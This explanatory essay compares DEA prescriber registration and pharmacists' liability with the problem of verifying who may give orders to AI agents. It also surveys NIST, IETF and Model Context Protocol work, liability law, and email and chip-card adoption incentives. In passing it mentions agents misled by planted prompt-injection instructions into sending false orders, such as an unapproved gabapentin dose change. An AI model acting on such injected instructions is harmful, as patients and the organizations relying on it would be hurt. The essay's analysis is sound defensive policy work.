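A signature is useful to a pharmacist only if someone has decided who may sign for what. For controlled substances, the DEA decides this through registration. Anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses these drugs must register unless the law exempts them, and the DEA can suspend or revoke the registration.

The register is becoming more detailed. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a rule published on December 2, applies to doctors who prescribe by video or phone to patients they have never examined in person. From January 2027, a doctor can apply for a registration that covers Schedules III to V, while psychiatrists, hospice physicians and certain other specialists can apply for one that includes Schedule II. Unless they are exempt, they will also need a DEA registration for each state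 where they treat patients this way. The register will therefore record which drugs a doctor may order under these rules and where the patient may be, which is close to the list of permissions that an AI agent's software needs.

The DEA had also proposed to register the online platforms that connect patients with doctors, but it is no longer pursuing the proposal. Prosecutors can still charge the people who run these platforms. According to the US Department of Justice, a jury convicted the founder and the clinical president of Done, an online company, in November 2025 over a scheme that supplied more than 40 million stimulant pills.

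In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorized, so an honest mistake is not a crime. State boards can act without that proof, and a patient can sue for negligence. A doctor who sells one bad prescription risks a career's income, and a pharmacist who fills it takes a similar risk under corresponding responsibility.

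Penalties can improve an AI agent's behavior only through people who can change its software or permissions, or decide not to use it. The agent itself has no career to lose, and if a clinic switches off a misled agent and starts another, the replacement may make the same mistake the next day.

### Who fills these roles for AI agents

Organizations already perform some of these roles for agents, though seldom the same organizations in every case.

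| Role | For controlled drugs | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of who may give orders | DEA and state boards | The organization that runs the agent, for its own staff and software |
| Confirm identity before issuing a credential | A government-approved company | The employer, or a company that manages logins |
| Audit the software | An outside auditor, at least every two years | Testers whom the developer or customer hires, usually by choice |
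| Withdraw the authority to act | DEA and state boards | The operator, or the supplier of the model or tool |
| Pay or face punishment for harm | Prescriber, pharmacist and their employers | Operator, developer or user, depending on the contract and the court |

The first row is the hardest to fill when the parties are strangers. A hospital knows which of its doctors may change a dose and can give its agent that list. An agent that receives a signed order from another company can verify that company's key, but it may be unable to find out whether the employee who used the key was entitled to place the order.

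Insurers could do part of the auditor's job, because they have a reason to find out how an agent works before covering it. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance for its AI system. If the system causes harm, an insurer can raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy. Few agents outside medicine do work that customers routinely expect to be insured this way.

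### Standards and law on agent identity

Much of the technical work reuses methods companies already have for logins and software. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST asked companies how to identify an agent, limit what it can do, record its actions and link them to a person, and reduce the damage from prompt injection. It also began a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative that month. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

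The Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote the standard for delegated tokens, has a working group, Web Bot Auth, developing ways for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025. Such a signature lets a website distinguish the real agent from an impostor, but not determine whether the user wanted the action or the agent was following a planted instruction.

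The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to tools. Its November 2025 version specifies how a tool should check an agent's token when the two communicate over the web, but it makes authorization optional. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still connect an agent to a tool that accepts orders from anyone.

Governments have done more about responsibility for harm than about proof of identity. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. In the European Union, a revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If a defect causes injury, property damage or data loss, people can claim compensation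 without proving that the maker was careless. A business that loses money because its agent paid a false invoice would have to rely on its contract or other law instead.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to keep logs and protect the systems from outsiders who try to change how they behave, which could include prompt injection. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents that recommends giving agents identities and keeping people accountable for them. None of these measures sets up a register like the DEA's or gives the recipient of an agent's order a duty like the pharmacist's.

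### The case for commercial pressure

Supporters of voluntary standards can point to email, where authentication spread without a law requiring it. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate email sent to their users, or risk having it rejected or marked as spam. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Senders had little choice but to comply, because the two companies receive so much of the world's email.

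Payment cards are a closer parallel, because the card networks used liability. From October 2015, their contracts generally made a US shop that had not installed a chip reader bear the cost of counterfeit fraud that a chip would have prevented. By the end of 2018, according to Visa, counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops that had installed the readers. The chip did not protect online payments, where a criminal needs only the card's details.

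A few companies also supply most of the leading AI models, and they could require signed approvals for risky actions in the tools they control. These requirements can change faster than a regulation. It took years to build working software that met the DEA's requirements for electronic prescriptions, and a similar law for agents could lock in today's methods while the technology changes.

### The case for compulsion

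Critics reply that someone has to bear the cost before the benefits appear. A sender has a financial reason to sign if

cost of signing < q × v + F,

where q is the share of recipients who refuse unsigned orders, v is what the sender loses if every recipient refuses, and F is the expected penalty for not signing. The cost is mostly enrollment, new software and staff time. If almost nobody refuses unsigned orders and there is no penalty, the right-hand side is close to zero.

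Recipients risk losing business if they require authentication before most senders can provide it. In early 2015, when fewer than 2% of New York's providers were ready to send electronic orders for controlled drugs, a pharmacy that insisted on them would have turned away nearly all its patients who needed those drugs. Each side therefore has reason to wait for the other. Similarly, a company whose shopping agent accepts unsigned instructions may win customers from a rival that requires signatures, at least until something goes wrong.

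Google and Yahoo raised q, and New York raised F. The card networks made shops pay for fraud, which has the same effect as raising F. These cases support the critics' claim that senders need outside pressure, but not their assumption that the pressure has to come from the government. Commercial pressure seems to work only when it comes from a recipient or network too large to avoid, and many of the organizations that will receive agents' orders, such as local pharmacies and small suppliers, are not that large.

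New York also shows that penalties can get senders to adopt a more secure method, but stopping forgers requires recipients to refuse the old one. By 2018, the threat of a penalty had been enough to get the state's doctors to send 85% of opioid prescriptions electronically, although pharmacies still accepted paper. A forger who never intended to obey the law could still use a paper form unless the pharmacist rejected it. A law requiring AI companies to sign their agents' instructions would have the same weakness if other agents and tools kept accepting unsigned ones.

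### Compulsion inside the clinic

The clinic with the refill inbox can solve part of this problem without a law, because the medical director who orders a dose change and the recipient of the order work for the same organization. The clinic can give its doctors signing tokens, tell them that the agent will ignore dose changes sent by email, and configure the software to reject unsigned ones from the same day. In the formula, q immediately becomes one. The director may find the form a nuisance, but cannot take the order to an agent with looser rules.

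The clinic also has a strong reason to do it, because the clinic and its prescribers have duties that predate AI agents. If the agent sends the false order for 800 milligrams of gabapentin and the patient is harmed, the patient can sue the clinic, and a state board can ask the prescriber named on the renewal why nobody checked it.

The clinic has much less influence over the pharmacy that receives its renewals. It could sign each renewal and attach proof that a doctor approved any change, but the pharmacy's software may have no field for the proof, and the pharmacy may have no reason to look for it. The federal signing rules don't cover gabapentin, and a small clinic can't make a pharmacy chain change its systems. A regulator, an insurer or a very large customer would probably have to require these measures for orders that pass between organizations.
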